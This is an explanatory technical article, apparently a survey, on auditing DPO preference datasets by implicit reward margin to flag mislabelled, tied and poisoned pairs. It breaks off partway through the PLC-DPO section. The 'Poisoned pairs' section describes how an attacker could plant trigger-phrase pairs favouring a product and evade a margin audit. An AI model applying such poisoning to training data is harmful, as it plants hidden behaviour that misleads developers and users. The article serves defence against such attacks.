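# Finding mislabelled and poisoned preference pairs with DPO's implicit reward margin

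## Preference pairs, DPO and the implicit reward margin

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between responses. Each comparison, called a preference pair, consists of a prompt and two responses, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method as a simpler way to achieve the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, an older procedure, developers fit a separate reward model to the comparisons and then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. DPO needs no separate reward model because the language model it trains also provides a score for each response. If these scores contradict the label on a pair, the label may be wrong. A margin audit ranks the pairs in a dataset by how strongly the scores contradict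 their labels and flags the top-ranked pairs.

Two problems limit how much we can trust such an audit, and both depend on what the score measures. A pair that scores badly may be mislabelled, or it may record a minority opinion among the annotators. Someone who knows how the audit works may also have planted bad pairs.

### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

In Rafailov and colleagues' procedure, a language model generates two responses to each prompt and human labellers mark the one they prefer. Many developers instead reuse public datasets, often ones labelled by another language model. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) attributes errors in both human and model labels to disagreement between annotators, biases of model judges, and superficial cues such as length or confident wording. Most datasets also don't show how firm a label is. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn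 Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) observes that the vast majority either used a single rater or released only the aggregated verdict, so a narrow majority looks the same as a unanimous one.

To learn from such labels, DPO needs an assumption about how they arise. It uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every response a hidden reward r and makes the probability of preferring A to B depend only on the difference:

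P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The function σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a difference of 1 gives 0.73, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. So even a dataset with no mistakes contains labels that favour the lower-reward response. At a difference of 1, about 27% of labels do. The model also assumes one reward scale for everybody and treats disagreement between people as random variation around it.

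### The DPO loss and the margin

RLHF trains the language model, called the policy, to earn high reward while a penalty keeps it close to a frozen reference model, usually the policy's own starting point. A number β sets the strength of the penalty. For any reward function, this problem has a known exact solution, and Rafailov and colleagues turned the solution round to express the reward through the policy that would be optimal for it:

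r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

Here x is the prompt, y a response, π(y|x) the probability that the policy generates y, and π_ref(y|x) the same for the reference model. Z(x) is a normalising constant that nobody can compute cheaply, since it sums over all possible responses. But it depends on the prompt alone. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other, and what remains is the implicit reward margin:

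margin = β × ( log [π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)] − log [π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)] )

The first logarithm measures how far training has raised or lowered the chosen response relative to the reference model, and the second does the same for the rejected response. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, use the name implicit reward margin; other papers write "reward margin" or "implicit reward gap". By the Bradley-Terry formula, σ(margin) is the probability that the model assigns to the label as recorded. DPO minimises the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over all pairs:

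loss = −log σ(margin) = log(1 + e^(−margin))

Take β = 0.1 and a pair with these log-probabilities, each of them a sum over all the tokens of a response:

| Response | Policy | Reference | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | −120 | −118 | −2 |
| Rejected | −95 | −100 | +5 |

The margin is 0.1 × (−2 − 5) = −0.7. The model's probability for the label is σ(−0.7) = 0.33, and the loss is 1.10. With the label reversed, the margin would be +0.7 and the loss 0.40.

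The policy in this example also gives the rejected response a much higher log-probability than the chosen one, −95 against −120, but that is not why the margin is negative. If training had instead moved the chosen response to −112 and the rejected one to −103, the rejected response would still be more likely, but the log-ratios would be +6 and −3 and the margin +0.9. Chen and colleagues stress this distinction. They found that most of the preference-trained models they examined gave the chosen response the higher likelihood less than 60% of the time on common datasets. An audit by raw likelihood would therefore flag many pairs whose margin agrees with the label.

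Because the loss falls steadily as the margin rises, sorting pairs by lowest margin gives the same order as sorting them by highest loss. Margins of −2, 0 and 2 correspond to losses of 2.13, 0.69 and 0.13. The two orders always match for one model at one point in training, but they can differ when an auditor averages over several models, as *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) does with the loss. For example, a pair with margins of −3 and +3 under two models has a mean margin of 0 and a mean loss of 1.55, while a pair with a margin of −0.5 under both has a lower mean margin but also a lower mean loss, 0.97.

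Before training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so every margin is 0 and the audit can't rank the pairs. The auditing model must already have learned from preference data. The size of a margin also depends on β, so a fixed cut-off is meaningless across training runs. With β = 0.01, a common setting, the log-probabilities in the table give a margin of −0.07. DPO also learns most from the pairs an auditor worries about. Rafailov and colleagues showed that it weights each pair's gradient by σ(−margin), which is 0.67 for the pair in the table and 0.05 for a pair with a margin of 3. A flipped pair, whose label is the reverse of the true preference, therefore gets more weight than the correctly labelled pairs that contradict it.

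### Why a wrong label should stand out

If most labels are sound, the model learns the pattern they share, and its margins go negative on the pairs that break it. For example, thousands of pairs in which the chosen response answers the question will outweigh one in which the chosen response ignores it. An audit based on these margins therefore works only if the errors are a minority and don't form a consistent pattern of their own. The margins must also be measured before the model fits the wrong labels, as a large network usually will if trained for long enough.

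Image classification researchers used loss to find mislabelled examples before DPO existed. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017) compared networks trained on real data with networks trained on random labels or random inputs, and found that networks learn simple patterns shared by many examples before they memorise individual ones. *Co-teaching* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2018) built a training method on that observation. In each small batch of data, two networks each select the examples with the smallest loss, on the theory that these are probably labelled correctly, and each network then trains on the other's selection. With 45% of the labels corrupted on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Co-teaching reached 87.6% test accuracy, against 56.5% for ordinary training. The method uses two networks because a single network that selects its own training data reinforces its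 early mistakes.

*Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking* (Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes the method closest to the DPO audit. Its margin is the network's score for the assigned class minus its highest score for any other class, averaged over training. A bird labelled as a dog gets a low value because the correctly labelled birds train the network to score it as a bird. On CIFAR100, a set of images in 100 classes, with 40% of labels corrupted, up to 40% of the correctly labelled images also had negative values, so zero was a poor cut-off. Pleiss and colleagues therefore assigned some images to an invented class, so that their labels were certainly wrong, and used the margins of those images to set the cut-off.

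*Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) found that networks memorise real human labelling errors more readily than artificial ones at the same error rate, because people err on misleading or ambiguous images. Testing an audit on random flips may well make it look better than it would on real mistakes. The small-loss principle is still used despite this, and *ChronoSelect* (2025) calls it a cornerstone of work on noisy labels. The idea that a label records a fact does not carry over from images to preferences, because two competent people can read the same pair of responses and choose differently.

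### Four reasons for a low margin

The audit is meant to find flipped labels. These occur when an annotator misreads the responses or clicks the wrong one, or when a model judge favours a response for being longer. Reversing the label or dropping the pair fixes the error.

In a tied pair, the responses are about equally good or equally bad. The label is arbitrary because the interface forces a choice, as Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) note in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*. The margins of tied pairs should be close to zero, whether positive or negative. That is low enough to rank them below most sound pairs, but reversing their labels gains nothing. Cho and colleagues use a broader tie category that also includes pairs for which the current margin gives too little evidence, so it mixes a property of the pair with the state of the model.

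Competent annotators may also disagree because their preferences differ. Chen and colleagues show that if a share α of raters prefers the chosen response, and DPO fits that share perfectly, the margin equals log(α / (1 − α)). The margin of −0.7 in the worked example corresponds to α = 0.33, so a perfectly trained model would produce it for a correct label from a rater in a one-third minority. Reversing that label would delete a true report of what the rater wanted. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* that DPO's assumption of uniform preferences already tends to skew models towards the majority, and an audit that removes minority labels would skew them further. The margin also cannot distinguish disagreement from indifference, because its ideal value is zero both for a population split evenly between two strong opinions and for one that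 does not care.

These categories also overlap in practice. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) simulates annotators who judge which of two preference pairs shows the stronger preference. It makes errors more likely when the two preferences are close in strength, on the grounds that annotators disagree more about ambiguous cases. If real annotators also make more errors in ambiguous cases, many flipped labels are on pairs whose two responses were nearly tied.

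Finally, the label may be correct and the model may not have learned it yet. *Memorization in deep learning* (2024), a survey, explains that unusual examples and mislabelled ones both go against the common pattern, and that networks learn neither well in early training. Gao and colleagues tested whether their highest-loss pairs were errors by reversing the labels on the worst 40% of a dataset. Performance still dropped when training reached those pairs, and they concluded that label noise was not the main cause. However, performance would also drop if a quarter of those labels were wrong, because reversing them all would corrupt the other three quarters. Their experiment with model size is better evidence. A model with 3 billion parameters did best when trained on the easiest 64% of the data, while one with 14 billion did best on the easiest 81%. Some pairs that are best left out for a small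 model are evidently good training data for a larger one.

In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) keep the pairs with the lowest margins because they consider them the most instructive. They report that training on the lowest-margin 10% of the data matched or beat other selection methods and often beat training on the full dataset. Their argument assumes well-labelled data with no negative margins, but they rank pairs by signed margin, which puts the most negative pairs first. Another team removes pairs for the same low score, and having only one label per pair limits how far any method can determine which choice is right.

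### Poisoned pairs

A poisoned pair is one that somebody inserted or altered on purpose to change how the trained model behaves. It need not have a low margin, because the margin compares the label with what the model has learned, and the model may have learned from the poisoned pairs. Suppose an attacker adds several hundred pairs whose prompts all contain an odd phrase and whose chosen responses all recommend a certain product. No sound pair contains the phrase, so none contradicts the planted pairs. They form a small, consistent pattern, and their margins can rise as the model learns it. An auditing model trained only on trusted data would not have learned the pattern. But an attacker could still pick pairs in which the response with the planted feature really is better, and then the label is correct and the margin is high under almost any model.

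Patterned errors can also do damage without an attacker. Luo and colleagues note that plain DPO starts out in the right direction when flips are unrelated to the pairs' features and those features are symmetrically distributed. A minority of flips tied to a feature can prevent this. In their simulations, the average angle between the preference direction DPO learned and the true one was 0.38 under random flips and 0.59 when the flips followed an irrelevant feature. The simulations used small linear models and no adversary, so they apply to poisoning only by analogy.

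### Measuring an audit

The detection rate is the share of flipped or poisoned pairs that the audit flags. The false-flag rate, which Luo and colleagues call swamping, is the share of sound pairs that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged pairs that are flipped or poisoned. The lower it is, the more of their time reviewers spend checking sound pairs.

Precision depends heavily on how common bad pairs are. If 1,000 of 10,000 pairs are flipped, an audit with a detection rate of 80% and a false-flag rate of 10% flags 800 flipped pairs and 900 sound ones, for a precision of 47%. If only 200 are flipped, the same audit flags 160 flipped pairs and 980 sound ones, and precision falls to 14%.

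All three measures require a cut-off, but AUROC does not. It is the probability that a randomly drawn bad pair ranks as more suspect than a randomly drawn sound one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Because AUROC depends only on order, margin and loss from the same model always have the same AUROC. It also does not change with the share of bad pairs, so precision can be poor despite a high AUROC when bad pairs are rare.

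Calculating any of these figures, including the detection rates in the experiments below, requires knowing which pairs are bad. Researchers usually reverse some labels themselves and treat the remaining pairs as correctly labelled. But UltraFeedback, a public dataset that many of these experiments use, already contains mislabelled pairs, as Gao and colleagues note, so some pairs counted as false positives may actually be mislabelled.

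## Auditing a dataset before training

Every margin is 0 at the start of a DPO run, so ranking the pairs before training requires a model that has already learned some preferences, along with the model it was trained from. The choice of preference-trained model largely determines how much compute the audit takes and which errors it makes.

### Where the margins can come from

The simplest way to get margins is a short DPO run on the dataset itself. *SeRA* (Ko, Dingliwal and colleagues, 2025) trains for one epoch on all the pairs, because no aligned model exists at that point, and uses the resulting margins to select pairs for later epochs. With TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, scoring the original pairs took 0.56 hours, compared with 3.27 hours for training. The weakness of this method is that the model scores labels it has already trained on. Training on a flipped pair raises that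 pair's margin, and further epochs raise it more.

Held-out scoring avoids this. An auditor splits the dataset into, say, five parts and trains five models, each on four of the parts, then scores each part with the model that did not train on it. The five runs use as much compute as four epochs on the full dataset. Two parts would take only one epoch's worth of compute, but each model would learn from only half the data. Margins from different models can have different spreads, so the auditor has to standardise them before merging them into one ranking. Pairs that share a prompt should stay in the same part, or a model will score near-copies of its own training data. Held-out scoring can't catch errors that run through the whole dataset. If the labellers favoured confident wording everywhere, all five models will learn to favour it too.

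A version that needs less compute trains one model on a small random sample and uses it to score the remaining pairs. In *Less is More*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025) train a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 2,000 random pairs, about 3% of UltraFeedback's 61,135, so nearly every pair is new to the auditing model. They also found that margins from models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters correlate strongly, which suggests that a small auditing model can replace a larger one. However, a model trained on only 2,000 pairs may learn little about rare subjects, and its margins there may be mostly noise.

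An auditor can compute margins without any training by using an already aligned model and the checkpoint it started from. But that model learned its preferences from other data, so a low margin may only mean that the two groups of labellers had different preferences. Deng and colleagues had this problem with a separate reward model that ranks highly on a public leaderboard. On HH, Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, training on the 2,000 pairs with the largest margins under that reward model gave a win rate of 82.25%, compared with 84.25% for 2,000 random pairs. The starting checkpoint can also be hard to get, since developers often publish only the final model.

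The remaining choice is to have people verify a small set of pairs and train the auditing model on those alone. This keeps the dataset's errors out of the auditing model. However, checking pairs by hand takes time, and a set of fifty or a hundred covers few subjects and reflects the preferences of whoever checked it.

### The audit step by step

1. Obtain the auditing model and the reference model it started from, and freeze both.
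2. Run both models over both responses in every pair. Store the four summed log-probabilities and the two token counts. Use the same prompt format as in training and count only the response tokens. For UltraFeedback this takes 244,540 passes, none of which needs gradients.
3. Compute the margins from the stored values. Because the values are on disk, trying another β or another length correction costs almost nothing.
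4. Correct for response length, and standardise the margins if several models contributed to them.
5. Sort the pairs from the lowest corrected margin to the highest.
6. Choose a cut. It can follow from a review budget, a fixed share of the data, or an estimate of how many labels are wrong.
7. Drop the flagged pairs, reverse their labels, or send them to a person.

The last two steps depend on each other, and we can see how from held-out margins. If the auditing model has never trained on a pair, reversing the label only changes the sign of the margin. So when labels are flipped at random, the distribution of margins for flipped pairs is the mirror image, around zero, of the distribution for sound pairs.

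If 10 of 100 pairs are flipped and the auditing model gives a positive margin to 70% of sound pairs, a cut at zero flags 7 flipped pairs and 27 sound ones. Dropping all 34 leaves 3 wrong labels in 66 pairs, which lowers the error rate from 10% to 4.5% but removes a third of the data. Reversing all 34 instead triples the number of wrong labels to 30, because relabelling at zero replaces the annotators' judgement with the model's, and the model is wrong more often. An auditor who wants to relabel needs a much stricter cut or a much better model.

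### Length and scale

A response's log-probability and log-ratio are both sums over its tokens. If training changed the log-probability of each token by an average of d, a response of n tokens has a log-ratio of about n × d. Suppose d is −0.02 for both responses in a pair, and the chosen response has 400 tokens while the rejected one has 100. The log-ratios are −8 and −2, and with β = 0.1 the margin is −0.6. The pair looks mislabelled even though the average change per token is the same for both responses. If the lengths were swapped, the margin would be +0.6.

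Chosen and rejected responses can both become less likely during DPO training. In one run that Deng and colleagues describe, with β = 0.01, the log-probability of chosen responses fell from about −400 to −1,400 and that of rejected responses from about −600 to −4,600. This case is extreme, since the model had started to produce garbled text.

Random variation in the log-ratio also adds up over tokens. If it is independent from one token to the next, its standard deviation grows with the square root of the response's length, so it is twice as large for 400-token responses as for 100-token ones. Long pairs are therefore overrepresented at both ends of the ranking, including the lowest 5% that an auditor might review.

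The usual correction is to divide each response's log-ratio by the number of tokens in the response before subtracting. In the example above, both values become −0.02 and the margin becomes 0. SimPO, a variant of DPO, uses a similar per-token average as its reward, but without a reference model. When Ko and colleagues applied their method to SimPO, the win rate over the starting model on UltraFeedback prompts was 71.6%, compared with 66.8% for repeated rounds of SimPO alone.

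However, averaging over tokens makes one false sentence count a quarter as much in a 400-token answer as in a 100-token one. The averaged margin is also not the log-odds that DPO fits, so σ(margin) is no longer the model's probability for the label. An auditor can instead keep the sums and rank each pair only against pairs of similar lengths.

Neither correction fully removes a preference for length that the model has learned from the labels. Ko and colleagues trained TinyLlama on all of UltraFeedback and found that length accounted for 13% of the variation in its implicit rewards for chosen responses, while GPT-4's quality scores accounted for 8%. An auditing model like this will give low margins to some correct labels because the better response was short. When Ko and colleagues trained on the 70% of pairs with the highest margins, the share explained by length fell to 8% and the share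 explained by GPT-4's scores stayed the same. However, training on fewer pairs also means less training, and the experiment doesn't separate that effect from the effect of removing low-margin pairs.

The scale of the margins matters less often. Ko et al. and Deng et al. both leave β out of the margin, which does not change a ranking from one model. Scale does matter when an auditor combines several models, and dividing each model's margins by a robust measure of their spread makes them comparable. Subtracting the mean as well moves the zero point, so a pair can have a negative standardised margin even when the model agrees with its label.

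### What the selection rules keep

Ko and colleagues' method, SeRA, trains on all the pairs for one epoch, then keeps the 70% with the highest margins in each later round. It fills the remaining 30% with new pairs, built from the model's own responses with the highest and lowest implicit rewards. SeRA updates the reference model each round, so a margin measures what the model learned in the previous round. In the third round, the score combines the two most recent rounds, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, to reduce the biases of any one model.

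The aim was to improve the policy, measured mainly by how often Claude 3, acting as judge, preferred its responses. Most of the results combine the effects of selection and the new pairs, but one comparison isolates selection. On HH, selection alone reached a win rate of 65.4%, compared with 63.0% for the same number of rounds without it. On TL;DR, a dataset of summaries of Reddit posts, the win rates were 61.0% with selection and 59.6% without.

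Ko and colleagues also swapped 40% of UltraFeedback's labels at random. The full method then reached 68.3%, against 56.2% for repeated DPO, and they concluded that selection had filtered out the swapped pairs. That may be right, but they do not report how many swapped pairs it dropped. The self-generated pairs, whose labels they had not swapped, could also explain part of the gain.

Different auditing models largely agree on which pairs to keep. Ko and colleagues compared the sets kept by TinyLlama, Pythia and Mistral models and found a Jaccard similarity (shared pairs divided by all pairs in either set) of at least 0.83. At 0.83, two models share about 78% of the pairs they drop, compared with 30% by chance. But all these models learned from the same labels and may have picked up the same mistakes.

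Deng and colleagues' results give a reason for that worry. Their implicit margins from models of different sizes correlated strongly with each other but barely correlated with margins from the external reward model. Many pairs with a high margin of one kind, implicit or external, had a strongly negative margin of the other.

Their method, BeeS, therefore demotes a pair if any source gives it a low margin. It clips each margin to a range from −2 to an upper limit near the top of the data and rescales the result to a number p between 0 and 1. For two sources it combines the numbers as

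score = p₁p₂ / (p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂))

If the upper limit were 8 for both sources, a pair with margins of 6 and −1 would have p = 0.8 and p = 0.1, which combine to a score of 0.31. A pair with a margin of 4 from each source would have p = 0.6 for both and a score of 0.69. A margin of −2 or lower from either source gives p = 0, which makes the score 0 unless the other source's margin reaches the upper limit. Deng and colleagues call the score a probability, but a margin of 0 gives p = 0.2 in this example rather than 0.5, so it is safer to use the score only to rank pairs.

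To test the selection, they trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on subsets of 2,000 pairs and had GPT-4 judge the results:

| Training pairs | TL;DR win rate (%) | HH win rate (%) | UltraFeedback win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.50 | 84.25 | 82.86 |
| Highest implicit margins | 30.75 | 92.25 | 89.81 |
| Implicit margins near zero | 43.00 | 81.25 | 77.14 |
| Lowest implicit margins | 19.75 | 32.00 | 37.02 |
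| BeeS | 83.25 | 90.25 | 91.68 |
| Full dataset | 36.75 | 92.00 | 80.99 |

Models trained on the pairs with the lowest implicit margins did far worse than models trained on random pairs on all three datasets, and Deng and colleagues call such low-margin pairs toxic. This is encouraging for an auditor, but it doesn't show that the labels were wrong, and nobody checked them. A model trained only on pairs that contradict the auditing model learns the opposite preferences, and a judge who shares the majority's taste will mark it down even if every label is an honest minority opinion. Deng and colleagues also removed pairs with extreme margins before forming these subsets, so the test excludes the very lowest pairs, which an audit would flag first.

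High margins don't guarantee quality either. On TL;DR, training on the pairs with the highest implicit margins gave worse results than training on random pairs. Length may be part of the reason, since these margins were summed over tokens and GPT-4's instructions asked for concise summaries, but the paper does not test this. Using the external reward model as well improved results on TL;DR but added little on UltraFeedback. There, with 6,000 pairs and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, BeeS reached a length-controlled win rate of 19.53%, compared with 19.33% for implicit margins alone.

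Ru, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *RMO*, filter pairs by comparing a model before and after training. Their method, Reward Margin Optimization, defines the margin as the log-probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. It uses no reference model, so the margin isn't zero before training. The first filtering step removes a pair if its margin is negative under the base model and even lower under a proxy model trained on the full dataset.

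The change in this log-probability difference from base to proxy equals the DPO margin divided by β, with the base model as reference. The step therefore removes pairs with a negative DPO margin, but only where the base model gave the rejected response the higher probability. Longer responses have lower summed log-probabilities, so this will mostly happen when the chosen response is longer. A flipped pair whose chosen response is much shorter will usually stay in the dataset.

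A second step randomly removes some of the pairs whose margin under the proxy is close to zero, whether positive or negative. The printed formula instead gives small margins a high chance of being kept, so anyone implementing the step should follow the prose description. The method requires a full training run for the proxy before the real one, and the proxy is trained on every label it scores.

Ru and colleagues measured win rates against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of test questions, with GPT-4o as judge. Filtering out 6% of the pairs raised the length-controlled win rate by between 2 and 4 percentage points on four small models. When they also arranged the training batches to contain a wide range of margins, filtering added almost nothing on the smallest Llama model (56.43% with filtering, 56.39% without). In a separate test that varied only the second step, the win rate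 peaked when they filtered 10%. That result supports removing ambiguous pairs but is little evidence for or against removing contradicted ones. As with BeeS, the experiments involved no flipped labels.

### Perplexity and a small clean set

An earlier method relies on verified pairs instead of a reference model. *Perplexity-aware Correction for Robust Alignment with Noisy Preferences* (Kong, Xu and colleagues, 2024) scores pairs by perplexity, which measures how unlikely a text is under a model. Its logarithm is the average negative log-probability per token. The paper's score, PPLDiff, is the log perplexity of the prompt with the chosen response minus that of the prompt with the rejected one. A high value means that the text with the rejected response is more likely per token under the model, which makes the label suspect.

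Because the score is an average, long responses don't inflate it the way they inflate a summed margin. But the average includes the prompt's tokens, so a long prompt shrinks the difference between two short responses. Without a reference model, the score also mixes what the model has learned about preferences with how fluent or predictable each response already was.

Before a model is aligned, its PPLDiff values vary from pair to pair but centre on zero and don't separate correct labels from flipped ones. General chat training doesn't seem to change this much. On 10,000 random pairs from HH, PPLDiff averaged −0.133 for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and −0.139 for its chat version, although these averages don't measure how well either model ranks individual pairs.

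The method, PerpCorrect, therefore trains a surrogate model with DPO on about 50 clean pairs. The scores of correctly labelled pairs then move below zero and those of flipped pairs above it. Kong and colleagues fit two normal curves to the scores of the whole dataset, mirror images around zero, and place the cut where the curves cross. If the centres lie at −m and +m, both curves have standard deviation s, and a share ε of labels is flipped, the crossing point is

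cut = (s² / 2m) × log((1 − ε) / ε)

With m and s both equal to 1, the cut is 0.69 when 20% of labels are flipped and 1.95 when 2% are. The method therefore requires stronger evidence to reverse a label when errors are rarer. As with Reward Margin Optimization, the printed algorithm has the comparison backwards and relabels pairs below the cut instead of above it.

A surrogate trained on only 50 pairs leaves the two curves overlapping heavily. PerpCorrect then adds the pairs with the most extreme scores to the surrogate's training data, reversing the labels of those scored as flipped, and repeats the process for several rounds. It keeps the corrected dataset from the round in which the fitted curves overlap least. If the surrogate gives some kind of pair extreme scores in the wrong direction, this step trains it on the resulting wrong labels, and the overlap won't reveal the problem because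 it is computed from the same scores.

Kong and colleagues flipped labels at random and measured reward accuracy, roughly how often the trained model ranks test pairs correctly, but they do not report how many flipped labels the method found. With 40% of labels flipped in Golden HH, a variant of the HH dataset, correction raised the accuracy of a Llama 2 model from 53.15% to 94.92%. In a separate comparison, accuracy rose from 81.40% with 10 clean pairs to 95.43% with 50, but only to 96.04% with 200. Total running time doubled from about 12 hours to 24.

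Golden HH is an easy dataset, and results were weaker on OASST1, a collection of conversations written and rated by volunteers. With 10% of the OASST1 labels flipped, correction raised the accuracy of phi-2, a small Microsoft model, from 66.94% to 71.34%. If the surrogate ranked pairs about as well as the final model did, relabelling everything past zero would have increased the number of wrong labels, so the gain probably depended on the stricter cutoff.

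## Flagging and correcting pairs during training

A margin audit before training needs a preference-trained model, which usually takes an extra training run to produce. An ordinary DPO run already trains such a model and computes its margin on every pair as part of the loss. Several methods use these margins to flag suspect pairs during training and change how those pairs affect the next update. This adds almost no compute. Cho and colleagues timed 110 training steps at 377 seconds with their method, PLC-DPO, and 378 seconds with plain DPO. However, the policy scores the same labels it is learning from, so its margins are informative for only part of the run.

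### When the margin carries information

Early in training, margins are close to zero and mostly reflect the first few batches. If β = 0.01 and the chosen response's log-ratio is 5 higher than the rejected response's, the margin is 0.05 and the model gives the label a probability of 0.51. The sign of such a small margin is very weak evidence about whether the label is correct.

Late in training, the policy may have memorised the flipped labels. This is mostly not a problem in the first epoch, because the policy scores each pair before training on it. The evidence for memorisation comes mainly from image classifiers, though, and two epochs may not be enough to spoil a language model's margins. When Luo and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model, their flags became more precise in the second epoch. But they trained only a small set of added parameters, which probably leaves less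 room for memorisation than full fine-tuning.

In *wDPO*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with DPO for three epochs and tracked how much each pair contributed to the gradient. The share from the top 30% of pairs fell and then rose, until fewer than 30% of the pairs accounted for more than half of the total. They explain that consistent and inconsistent pairs contribute about equally before the model has a reliable preference direction, and that the inconsistent pairs dominate once it fits the consistent ones. An inconsistent pair is therefore already among the strongest influences on the policy by the time it is easy to spot.

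Most of these methods therefore begin with a warm-up of plain DPO. Liu and colleagues' method, wDPO, starts correcting labels after 30% of training. PLC-DPO's default warm-up is 7%, and Luo and colleagues' method, RW-DPO, uses the same share for language models (43 of 621 updates in a two-epoch run). Seven per cent is short, since the learning rate in those runs was still rising until 10%. PLC-DPO also increases its corrections gradually, and in one set of runs the first 20% of training accounted for 1.9% of the total correction.

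Margins also grow as training proceeds, so a fixed cut-off flags more and more pairs. Luo and colleagues point out that down-weighting contradicted pairs makes the margins grow even faster. PLC-DPO and RW-DPO both standardise their margins, but in different ways:

PLC-DPO: z = (margin − running mean) / running standard deviation

RW-DPO: z = margin / robust spread

PLC-DPO updates its mean and variance after every batch. By default, the old value gets a weight of 0.98 and the new batch 0.02, so the average covers roughly the last 50 batches. RW-DPO takes the 2,000 most recent margins and finds their median distance from their median, which a few extreme margins barely change. It then multiplies this distance by 1.4826 so that the result equals the standard deviation for normally distributed data.

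Only PLC-DPO subtracts the mean, so the two values can differ in sign. If margins have a mean of 1 and a spread of 1, a pair with a margin of 0.5 gets z = −0.5 in PLC-DPO and +0.5 in RW-DPO.

Standardising makes the warm-up more necessary because it removes information about the margins' size. A margin of −0.02 when the spread is 0.01 gives the same RW-DPO value, −2, as a margin of −2 when the spread is 1. PLC-DPO limits this effect by setting a minimum for the standard deviation it divides by.

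### Dropping pairs under a budget

The simplest response to a flag is to stop training on the pair. *ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) combines this with a change to the loss. Luo and colleagues describe it as learning a non-negative weight for each pair under a budget for how much data to keep. In outline, the problem is to

minimise Σ wᵢ × lossᵢ, with wᵢ ≥ 0 and Σ wᵢ = K

where K is the number of pairs to retain. If no weight can exceed 1, the solution for a fixed policy is to give weight 1 to the K pairs with the lowest loss and weight 0 to the rest. Training then continues with these weights, and the selection repeats. A dropped pair can return if its loss has fallen by the next round.

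The budget K determines how many pairs the method drops, regardless of how many labels are wrong. With 10,000 pairs and K = 8,000, it drops 2,000. If 500 labels are flipped, at least 1,500 of the dropped pairs are correctly labelled.

ROPO also uses what Cho and colleagues call a noise-aware loss, which might help by changing how strongly a training step pushes each pair's margin upwards. In DPO, the strength of this push is σ(−margin), which is largest for the pairs with the most suspicious labels. If the loss were σ(−margin) itself, without the logarithm, the strength would be σ(margin) × σ(−margin), which peaks at 0.25 when the margin is zero and falls to 0.05 at a margin of −3, where DPO's is 0.95. A loss of this shape down-weights strongly contradicted pairs without flagging them.

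### Correcting a few pairs and capping the rest

wDPO keeps every pair. In its first stage, it mixes the loss for the recorded label with the loss for the reversed label:

mixed loss = (1 − w) × [−log σ(margin)] + w × [−log σ(−margin)]

To choose w, Liu and colleagues calculate how much the loss would fall if the label were reversed. This gain equals −margin, and they set it to zero for pairs with positive margins. They then apply sparsemax, which subtracts a common threshold from all the gains in a batch and sets any negative results to zero, with the threshold chosen so that the results sum to 1. Finally, they multiply the results by a correction budget, a fixed share of the batch size, and cap each weight at 1.

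For example, in a batch of eight pairs, a 10% budget is 0.8 of a pair. If three margins are negative, at −1.2, −0.7 and −0.1, the gains are 1.2, 0.7 and 0.1. Sparsemax subtracts 0.45 from each and sets negative results to 0, leaving 0.75, 0.25 and 0. Multiplying these by the 0.8 budget gives weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0. The pair with a margin of −0.1 keeps its full loss because its weight is 0.

Even a weight of 0.6 doesn't reverse the first pair. The mixed loss pushes the margin upwards by

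push = σ(−margin) − w

because σ(margin) and σ(−margin) add up to 1. For the pair at −1.2 the push falls from 0.77 to 0.17, which still favours the recorded label. The direction changes only if w exceeds σ(−margin), so much of what Liu and colleagues call label correction is really down-weighting.

The method also depends on the scale of the margins, since it doesn't standardise them. If all the margins in the example were a tenth as large, sparsemax would put some weight on the reversed label of every pair in the batch instead of only a few, including 0.08 for each of the five pairs with positive margins. The allocations always sum to 1, so the formula gives weight to reversed labels even when nothing in the batch looks wrong. A batch with only positive margins would need special handling in the code.

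The second stage caps the highest losses, a technique that statisticians call winsorising. It finds a chosen quantile of the mixed losses in the batch and pulls each loss above it part of the way down:

capped loss = (1 − λ) × mixed loss + λ × threshold

The further a loss lies above the threshold, the larger its λ. Batches with many negative or weak margins get more capping overall. If the threshold is 0.9 and a pair has a mixed loss of 1.5 and λ = 0.5, the capped loss is 1.2. With λ and the threshold held constant, capping halves the pair's gradient.

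Liu and colleagues intend this stage for ambiguous comparisons, but a tied pair with a margin near zero has a loss of only about 0.69. That loss will be among the highest in the batch only if the policy already fits most of the batch well. Pairs with strongly negative margins, whatever the cause, are more likely to have the highest losses, so the cap probably acts mostly on negative-margin pairs that the first stage left in place.

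### Weighing three explanations

PLC-DPO assigns each pair three weights: one for a clean label, one for a flipped label and one for a tie. It calculates a score for each state from the standardised margin z:

clean: log p_clean + z / τ_dir

flipped: log p_flip − z / τ_dir

tied: log p_tie − |z| / τ_tie

The constants p are initial preferences for each state, and the two τ values control how quickly the evidence builds up. A softmax over the scores gives weights q that add up to 1. Cho and colleagues caution that these weights guide training and aren't calibrated probabilities that a label is wrong.

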